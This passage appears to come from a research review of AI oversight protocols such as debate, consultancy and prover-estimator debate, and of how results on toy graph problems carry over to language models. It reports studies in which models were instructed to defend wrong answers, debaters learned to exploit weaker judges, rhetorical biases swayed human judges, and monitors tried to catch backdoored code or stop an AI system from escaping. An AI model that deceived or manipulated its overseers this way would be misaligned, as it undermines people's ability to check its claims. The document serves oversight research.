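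These results fit the distinction between informational and computational gaps. Debaters can quote text the judge has never seen, and the judge in this experiment had a tool to confirm that quotations were genuine. A debater who is better at mathematics has to explain a calculation that the judge may be unable to follow. All players in the graph experiment saw the same graphs, so that experiment is closer to the tasks on which debate helped little.

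Kenton and colleagues also let the model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was equally convinced by correct and incorrect choices. In debate, the judge was much better at resisting incorrect choices, but slightly less likely to accept correct ones. The better protocol can therefore depend on how harmful it is to accept a false claim relative to rejecting a true one.

Elasky and colleagues' consultancy is a fairer baseline in one respect, because the proposer defends its own solution. Debate beat it with only three of the five pairs of models. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions that the judge rejected stayed about the same.

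Almost all of this benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that the number of turns made little difference. Further rounds mattered more in the graph problems, perhaps because each message there held only one or two nodes. A critic using ordinary language can put a failing input and an explanation of the bug into one message.

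Debate can help or harm depending on the judge. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose which statement they believed, once before the debate and once after.

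In debate, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), or from 38 to 53 correct answers from 92 people. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within the range of chance. The improvement in debate is statistically significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than tossing a coin. Some of the improvement might also come from people who guessed wrong and then guessed again, because random guesses would bring a group that started at 41.3% closer to 50%. The consultancy group started near 50%, so guessing again would not have raised its accuracy in the same way.

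Carro and colleagues ran two versions with model judges. In one, the judge relied on what it already knew. In the other, its instructions included a general belief about the topic, which was true for half the judges and false for the other half. The table gives accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No instructed belief | Instructed belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% → 90.40% | 51.51% → 52.52% |
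| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% → 95.96% | 52.52% → 53.79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% → 91.33% | 50.25% → 60.10% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% → 84.85% | 53.79% → 60.86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% → 78.95% | 52.27% → 50.75% |

Without an instructed belief, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one judge, GPT-5.2 (p = .044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, but the drop was not significant at the .05 level (p = .068). With instructed beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved significantly, while GPT-5.2, which had gained the most without them, barely changed.

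All five of these models were right at least 84% of the time before they read any arguments, so they were not very weak judges. Debate could mislead them as well as inform them. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, did much worse, with its accuracy falling from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.38% to 76.56% under that protocol. The model was most accurate when it answered alone, and Carro and colleagues found no significant difference between the two protocols after the exchange.

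Kenton, Elasky, Carro and their colleagues all used models that had not been trained under the protocols, so their rankings might change after training. Carro and colleagues mention two 2026 experiments on the effects of training. Wells and colleagues found that debate training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. A newer experiment by Kenton and colleagues found that debate training led to less of this exploitation than a standard method based on AI feedback.

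### Judges swayed by presentation

Jargon, padding and disguised fallacies can mislead judges who read ordinary text, but a prover that can only name nodes can't use them. The graph verifier's limits follow from its number of layers, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much an extra paragraph will influence a reader.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested debate with 369 people and four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, while the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases, by making the arguments longer, adding technical language, introducing logical fallacies, or anchoring the reader's judgment with information from early in the debate. Each person read one debate, either in its original form or with one side rewritten.

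The rewriting shifted verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so the evidence supports an effect only for the four combined. The longer arguments also included an extra supporting reason, so that method changed more than the style.

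Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if the rewriting moved at least one of six language model judges toward the manipulated side and none away from it. Without this selection, the average effect of rewriting would probably be smaller. But a debater trained to win would also keep the techniques that work, so the selection makes the test more relevant to training.

An honest debater can use the same techniques, but the experiment never had both debaters use them at once. If both did, the effects might partly cancel out. Even then, training would reward each debater for presentation skill as well as for finding the truth.

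Recognising the manipulation may help people resist it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

People were also right more often when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% against 41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. But the real culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could also explain the result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to run each story in both orders.

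Several judges might be less vulnerable than one. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, majority votes among people were correct 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% afterwards. Voting did not significantly improve the results of language model panels, and discussion sometimes made them worse. In three-judge panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively.

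## What a toy result allows one to conclude

No protocol came out best in every experiment with language models, so a ranking on graphs can't tell us which protocol to use with them. What a graph result does support depends on the claim one wants to make. A useful way to take the inference apart comes from König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. They discuss researchers who can't afford the experiment they would like to run on a large AI model, and who run a cheaper one instead. The ideal experiment would change one thing about the model's training and measure the effect:

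τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is the training recipe (the model's design, its data and so on), a is the change, ∅ means no change, y is the outcome, and E is an average over random variation. In the graph experiment, ψ includes the small networks, the graph pairs and the reinforcement learning. The change might be to replace a random prover with a trained one, and the outcome is the verifier's accuracy. But people want to know the effect under another recipe, in which language models check programs or contracts.

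### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues adapt four kinds of validity from the social sciences. *Statistical validity* concerns whether an estimate is reliable given limited data. Suppose a graph verifier rejects all of 1,000 non-isomorphic test pairs. With 95% confidence, it accepts fewer than 0.3% of such pairs from that prover. The same experiment gives much weaker evidence of how reliably training works. If ten out of ten training runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the same level of confidence. Small networks take little compute to retrain, so an experimenter can do more runs, and 59 successes in a row would show a success rate of at least 95%.

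*Internal validity* concerns whether the change an experimenter made caused the difference in results. Graph experiments do well here because one can swap the prover and keep everything else the same. Comparing protocols is harder, because a second prover adds a network to train and longer exchanges reduce the value of the final reward. If an experimenter tunes the learning rate for one protocol and reuses it for the others, some of the difference in accuracy will come from the tuning.

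*Construct validity* concerns whether an experiment measures what it is meant to measure. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research. To find out how much a language model reveals about its training data, researchers often fine-tune a finished model on the data several times, although the original training usually goes through the data once. Repetition makes the model memorize more, so the experiment overestimates the leak. Graph tests tend to err in the opposite direction. They measure how often one trained prover fools the verifier and use this to estimate how often any prover could, but the worst possible prover would fool it at least as often. Apart from sampling noise, the measured rate of false acceptance is therefore a lower bound on the soundness error.

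*External validity* means that the effect also holds under the recipe one cares about. According to König and colleagues, a lack of it is the main threat to experiments on small models, and ruling that out requires some experiments at the larger scale. Predictions from small models do sometimes succeed. In one case they cite, a team accurately predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But those were smaller versions of the same kind of model, and predictions have often failed when the training data or other parts of the recipe changed. Moving from a graph network to a language model changes the design, the data, the training method and the task all at once, so successful scaling predictions are little evidence that results on graphs carry over to language models.

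They conclude overall that researchers who use such stand-ins gain statistical and internal validity but put construct and external validity at risk. This fairly describes the graph experiment.

### When one counterexample is enough

External validity matters less when the aim is to refute a general claim. For example, Anil and colleagues' cooperative training refutes the claim that a verifier with perfect accuracy in training is sound. Their verifier was accurate with the prover it trained with but accepted every false claim from a new one. The prover's message was only one of 16 tokens, but that doesn't weaken the refutation, because the claim was supposed to hold for all verifiers.

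A success supports a much weaker kind of claim. The nip verifier's accuracy on graphs shows that questioning a prover helps for at least one combination of task, players and training method. Concluding that it also helps language models check code requires further evidence about language models and code.

A counterexample can come from arithmetic as well as from training. In *recursive debate*, one debater splits its claim into smaller claims and the other picks one to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. A dishonest debater has to make a false statement somewhere, and the hope is that an honest opponent can lead the judge to it.

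Suppose the liar claims that 91 is prime. If it were, 2⁹⁰ divided by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation doesn't reveal a factor. A composite number always has a factor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, which here is about 9.5. The liar can therefore split its claim into two statements, that no number from 2 to 5 divides 91 and that no number from 6 to 9 does. The honest debater has to challenge the second statement, because 7 divides 91. If it challenges the first, the liar wins, since that statement is true.

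Anyone can find the factor 7 of 91, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes. Both debaters can still run a fast test and be confident that such a number is composite. They know that one of the liar's statements is false, but neither can tell which. The honest debater can only guess which half to challenge in each round, and guessing right every time is about as likely as guessing the factor directly.

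This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses primality as a concrete example of it, and adds that obfuscation also emerged by itself in earlier experiments, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

The example refutes the claim that an honest debater who knows the right answer can always win a recursive debate with about as much effort as its opponent. The example assumes that factoring large numbers is hard, which nobody has proved. It also depends on the rules, because an honest debater who could present the fast test to the judge as an argument of its own would win without finding a factor. The example does not show how often the problem arises in arguments about code or law.

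Experiments on small graphs could easily have missed this problem. A liar could claim that two isomorphic graphs are different, divide the possible renamings into batches, and say that every batch fails. With 11 nodes, an opponent that can run a search will find a renaming that works and challenge the batch that contains it. But obfuscation needs a flaw that neither debater can find. König and colleagues make the general point that one can't study a behaviour with models too small to show it, and the same applies to problems that are too small.

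### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by no longer requiring the honest side to locate the flaw. One player, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim and for each combination of answers. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The prover gains in proportion to the error if it has the direction right, and loses in the same proportion if it doesn't. In the last round, a human judges what is true. Until then, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims.

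Suppose a dishonest prover says that a large composite number is prime and splits this claim into ten subclaims, each saying that a different range contains no factor. One range does contain a factor, and neither player knows which. The estimator can answer that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which fits its view that the number is composite. If the prover replies that one of these estimates is too low and the truth is then revealed, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, and to do better it would have to know where the factor is.

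Honest provers now face the difficulty. Suppose the number really is prime, and a dishonest estimator gives the same answers. The estimator is completely wrong about the main claim but off by only 0.1 on any one range, so an honest prover earns little by exposing the error.

The protocol therefore assumes that the argument is *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer changes with probability at most ρε. The argument from ten ranges has ρ = 10, because ten small doubts can add up to complete doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a claim about what most scientific studies find. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. At least ten of those 40 must be wrong for there to be no majority, so an estimator that rules out the majority must give some of the 40 at least a 25% chance of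 being wrong. Here ρ is 4, and it stays the same for any number of studies in that proportion. An honest prover can gain more from an error of that size than from the smaller doubts in the ten-range argument.

Only completeness depends on stability. If an argument is unstable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but an honest estimator can still avoid losing on average when the claim is false. The prover needs just one stable way to argue for its claim, and training should teach it to use that one. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a future protocol could have a proof checker such as Lean handle mathematical subclaims and leave less exact evidence to debate.

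They also estimate how much training a stable argument saves. With three rounds of ten subclaims each, a debater in an ordinary recursive debate that guesses where to look finds the flaw about once in 10³ = 1,000 debates. Prover-estimator debate needs on the order of ρ³ debates to give a useful training signal, or 64 if ρ is 4.

The guarantee's bound on the estimator's effort contains a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method for constructing one uses the true answers, which the players don't have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run this method.

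A toy problem would be useful for testing whether training can find such an estimator. For example, an experimenter can multiply two large primes and so know the factors of a number that neither player can factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always learns against an opponent that has adapted to it.

### When a failure may come from training

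The primality example is an argument about every possible honest debater with limited computing power, but a failed training run does not support such a general conclusion. Debate did not help on graphs, possibly because its rules allow no good solution, because naming nodes is too limited a language, or because training missed a solution that exists. These explanations cannot be distinguished by the accuracy figure, which would be the same under each.

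Writing the players by hand can sometimes rule out the first explanation. Hammond and Adam-Day don't discuss this, but debate with node messages can follow the Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé game if the two provers take turns. The prover arguing "not isomorphic" plays Spoiler, which is the verifier's role in nip, and its opponent plays Duplicator. As in nip, 11 exchanges are always enough. So debate can work on these graphs if it lasts long enough and the verifier can check connections.

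This makes training, or a limit on the number of rounds, a more likely explanation for the failure than the idea of debate itself. An experimenter could then start training from the handwritten players. If accuracy stayed high, the original networks had probably failed to find a solution that training would have kept. If accuracy fell, the rewards or the training method were pushing the players away from that solution.

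A failure in a toy setting is more conclusive than a success only in some cases. If a verifier accepts even one false claim, it is not perfectly sound, and one valid counterexample disproves a general theorem. But even a hundred failed training runs don't prove that a protocol can't work.

### What a verifier's own errors do to a guarantee

A protocol's guarantee can also fail to carry over because the verifier makes mistakes. In the non-isomorphism protocol of the 1980s, the verifier is a program that always compares the prover's answer with the coin flip correctly. People and neural networks are less dependable. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) derive guarantees for a person who questions a language model and sometimes gets a check wrong.

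Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and c the lowest probability that they do carry it out correctly. Assume the worst, namely that a false claim passes every botched check. It then passes a single check with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

In one round of the non-isomorphism protocol, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most q = 1/2. If the verifier gets only 90% of the checks right, this bound rises to 0.55, and the bound for ten rounds rises from about 0.1% to about 0.25%, which is still low. The errors affect true claims far more, because a single wrong check can lead to rejection. Over ten rounds, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls from 100% to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

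Asking more questions therefore doesn't always help. Suppose we want to accept at most 1% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. A verifier that gets 99% of its checks right can guarantee both with seven to ten rounds. For a verifier that gets 90% right, no number of rounds guarantees both under the same formulas. It needs eight rounds to meet the limit on false claims, but by then it is guaranteed to accept only 43% of true ones.

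Zhang and colleagues also show that many small checks can be safer than one large check. Their example is matrix multiplication, with invented figures for human reliability. One exact check of the whole result leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a false claim, because the person may make a mistake. Five easier random checks that take the same total effort leave a 3.3% chance. The advantage disappears if the large check is only half as demanding as they assumed.

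All these calculations require the bound for each check to hold regardless of what happened before it, and an average success rate doesn't establish that. For example, two verifiers might each miss 10% of flaws in a single check. The first makes its mistakes independently, so it has a 10% chance of missing any given flaw each time. The second always misses one kind of flaw, which makes up 10% of the total, and always catches the others.

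| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| False claims accepted after one check | 10% | 10% |
| False claims accepted after five checks | 0.001% | 10% |
| The same, if the prover chooses the flaw | 0.001% | 100% |

Even a small blind spot limits how much repeated checks can help. If one flaw in a hundred is undetectable to the verifier, and each check misses any other flaw 9% of the time, five checks still let through about 1% of false claims, nearly all of them because of the blind spot.

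The two-layer graph network's errors are shared across repetitions, because it gives the same answer about a hard pair each time unless the conversation adds something new. A judge who favours long arguments also has a blind spot. Repetition strengthens the non-isomorphism protocol because the verifier tosses a fresh coin in each round, which is not equivalent to asking the same judge the same question again.

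### Carrying measurements across tasks

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to transfer the shape of a curve, a more modest aim than transferring a guarantee. They want to predict how often a weaker overseer beats a stronger opponent, and they measure skill in Elo points, as in chess. A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

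Engels and colleagues tested their idea on a version of the game Nim. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The player who moves first can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers compared each model's rating in it with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The weakest models all played about equally badly. Above some level, the game rating rose with general ability, and it levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

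They then applied this curve, flat at both ends with a slope in the middle, to four games between an overseer and an opponent. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a killer among them. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for hidden malicious behaviour in a program. In Wargames, which takes place in a simulated story, a monitor tries to stop an AI system from escaping.

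The slopes differed a great deal. On one set of questions, more capable judges did better in Debate while more capable debaters gained nothing, but on another set both lines were mostly flat. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the reviewer. One could not have predicted any of this from Nim. Even the shape carries over only loosely, because Engels and colleagues allowed a straight line, or a line with one flat end, wherever that described the data better. Performance at Nim must level off for strong players because the game has a perfect strategy, but nobody knows whether deceiving a reviewer has a similar limit.

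"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates the chance that every step succeeds when trusted models oversee slightly stronger ones, which then oversee the next, up to a model 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The estimate is about 52% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10% in Backdoor Code and just over 9% in Wargames. A judge who guesses would be right half the time in Debate, so the 52% is not reassuring. The models in the study span only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so a gap of 400 is outside the range of the data.

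Backdoor Code shows how a curve can measure the wrong ability. The attackers' win rate rose steeply with capability, but the rise reflects programming skill more than skill at deception. More capable attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor was no more likely to escape the reviewer if a more capable model had written it.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues transfer a metric instead. They object to measuring protocols by the judge's accuracy because that accuracy depends on whether the models happen to be honest. When free to choose which answer to defend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right one on more than 90% of a sample of school mathematics questions, so a judge that believed whatever it was told would be right on more than 90% of them without any oversight.

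Their alternative, the *agent score difference*, compares two runs on the same question. In one the agent argues for the true answer, and in the other for the false one:

agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

Each p is the probability the judge gives to the answer the agent has just defended. If the judge gives a truthful agent 0.8 and a lying one 0.6, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or about 0.29. The gullible judge gives both 1 and scores zero, as it should, because the agent is rewarded equally for lying and for telling the truth.

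In a small experiment with 100 mathematics questions and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they used a variant of the metric that runs from −2 to 2:

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides without hearing an argument | 1.235 |
| Judge hears one argument | 1.229 |
| Judge questions one agent | 0.283 to 0.367 |
| Two agents debate | 1.366 to 1.423 |

Questioning a single agent was by far the worst protocol here, but nip, which also has a verifier question one prover, was the best on graphs. The two settings differ in too many ways to say why. For example, the judge in this experiment had no training in how to question an agent. The contrast is a reason not to treat asking questions as good or bad in general.

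The metric works for any protocol in which agents can argue for either answer, including one about graphs, but the scores don't carry over because they depend on how well the agents lie. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues only told their agents to argue for the wrong answer, and a better liar would raise p(false) and lower the score. An average can also hide a few questions on which lying is highly rewarded, so Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst scores.

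Engels and colleagues also used instructions to produce deception, as did Zhang and colleagues in a test with 198 science questions. In the latter test, the prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was told the right answer and instructed to defend a wrong one. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, accepted 12 of the 198 defences. When Sonnet was also told that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither rate is an upper limit, because a prover trained against Haiku might find better lies and, as Zhang and colleagues point out, their two instructions don't cover every strategy.

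### For and against toy tests

If a protocol fails because of its rewards, it will probably fail with language models too, and such failures are easiest to discover on small problems. Private codes arose in small networks because both players benefited from them, and that incentive doesn't depend on the size of the networks. Exact answers also let an experimenter measure the soundness error directly by trying every short conversation, which nobody can do for arguments in English. Experiments with today's language models also require extrapolation, from models told to lie to models that might lie for reasons of their own, and from exam questions to work that nobody can check. These experiments have less reliable labels and far fewer repetitions than those on small problems.

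On the other hand, the worst failures of oversight may come from abilities that small networks lack, such as writing a fluent explanation that hides a false premise. A protocol could then pass every graph test and still fail on a contract. Graph results have also been a discouraging guide to ranking protocols, since selecting by them would have ruled out mnip, which tied for the best accuracy on code. If researchers can attribute a success to the convenience of the task and a failure to poor training, it is unclear which result would change their minds. Language models are now cheap enough to test directly, and the results, however noisy, concern the kind of system that needs oversight.

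Much of this disagreement depends on whether most failures come from the incentives or from what the players can say and understand. Graph tests are an efficient way to find the first kind but will miss the second. Researchers could gather evidence on this by checking whether failures such as private codes, once found on toy problems, also appear in language models trained under the same rewards.

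### What a graph benchmark should report

A few additions would make results on graphs much easier to interpret:

- **Both error rates.** False acceptances and false rejections need separate figures for each level of difficulty, with the number of pairs behind them.
- **Baselines.** These include the verifier alone, the verifier with a random prover, and the calculated limit on what it can do without help.
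- **Attacks on the frozen verifier.** Readers need to know how long the new provers trained, and whether the experimenter tried every possible conversation.
- **Repeated verdicts on each pair.** These show whether the verifier's errors are independent or shared, and which pairs it gets wrong most often.
- **Every training run.** The report should include the failed runs and the amount of tuning that each protocol received.
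- **A handwritten solution for any protocol that fails.** If one exists, the failure does not count against the protocol's rules.
- **A prediction for language models.** The experimenter should write down in advance which result ought to carry over, and which finding would show that it doesn't.
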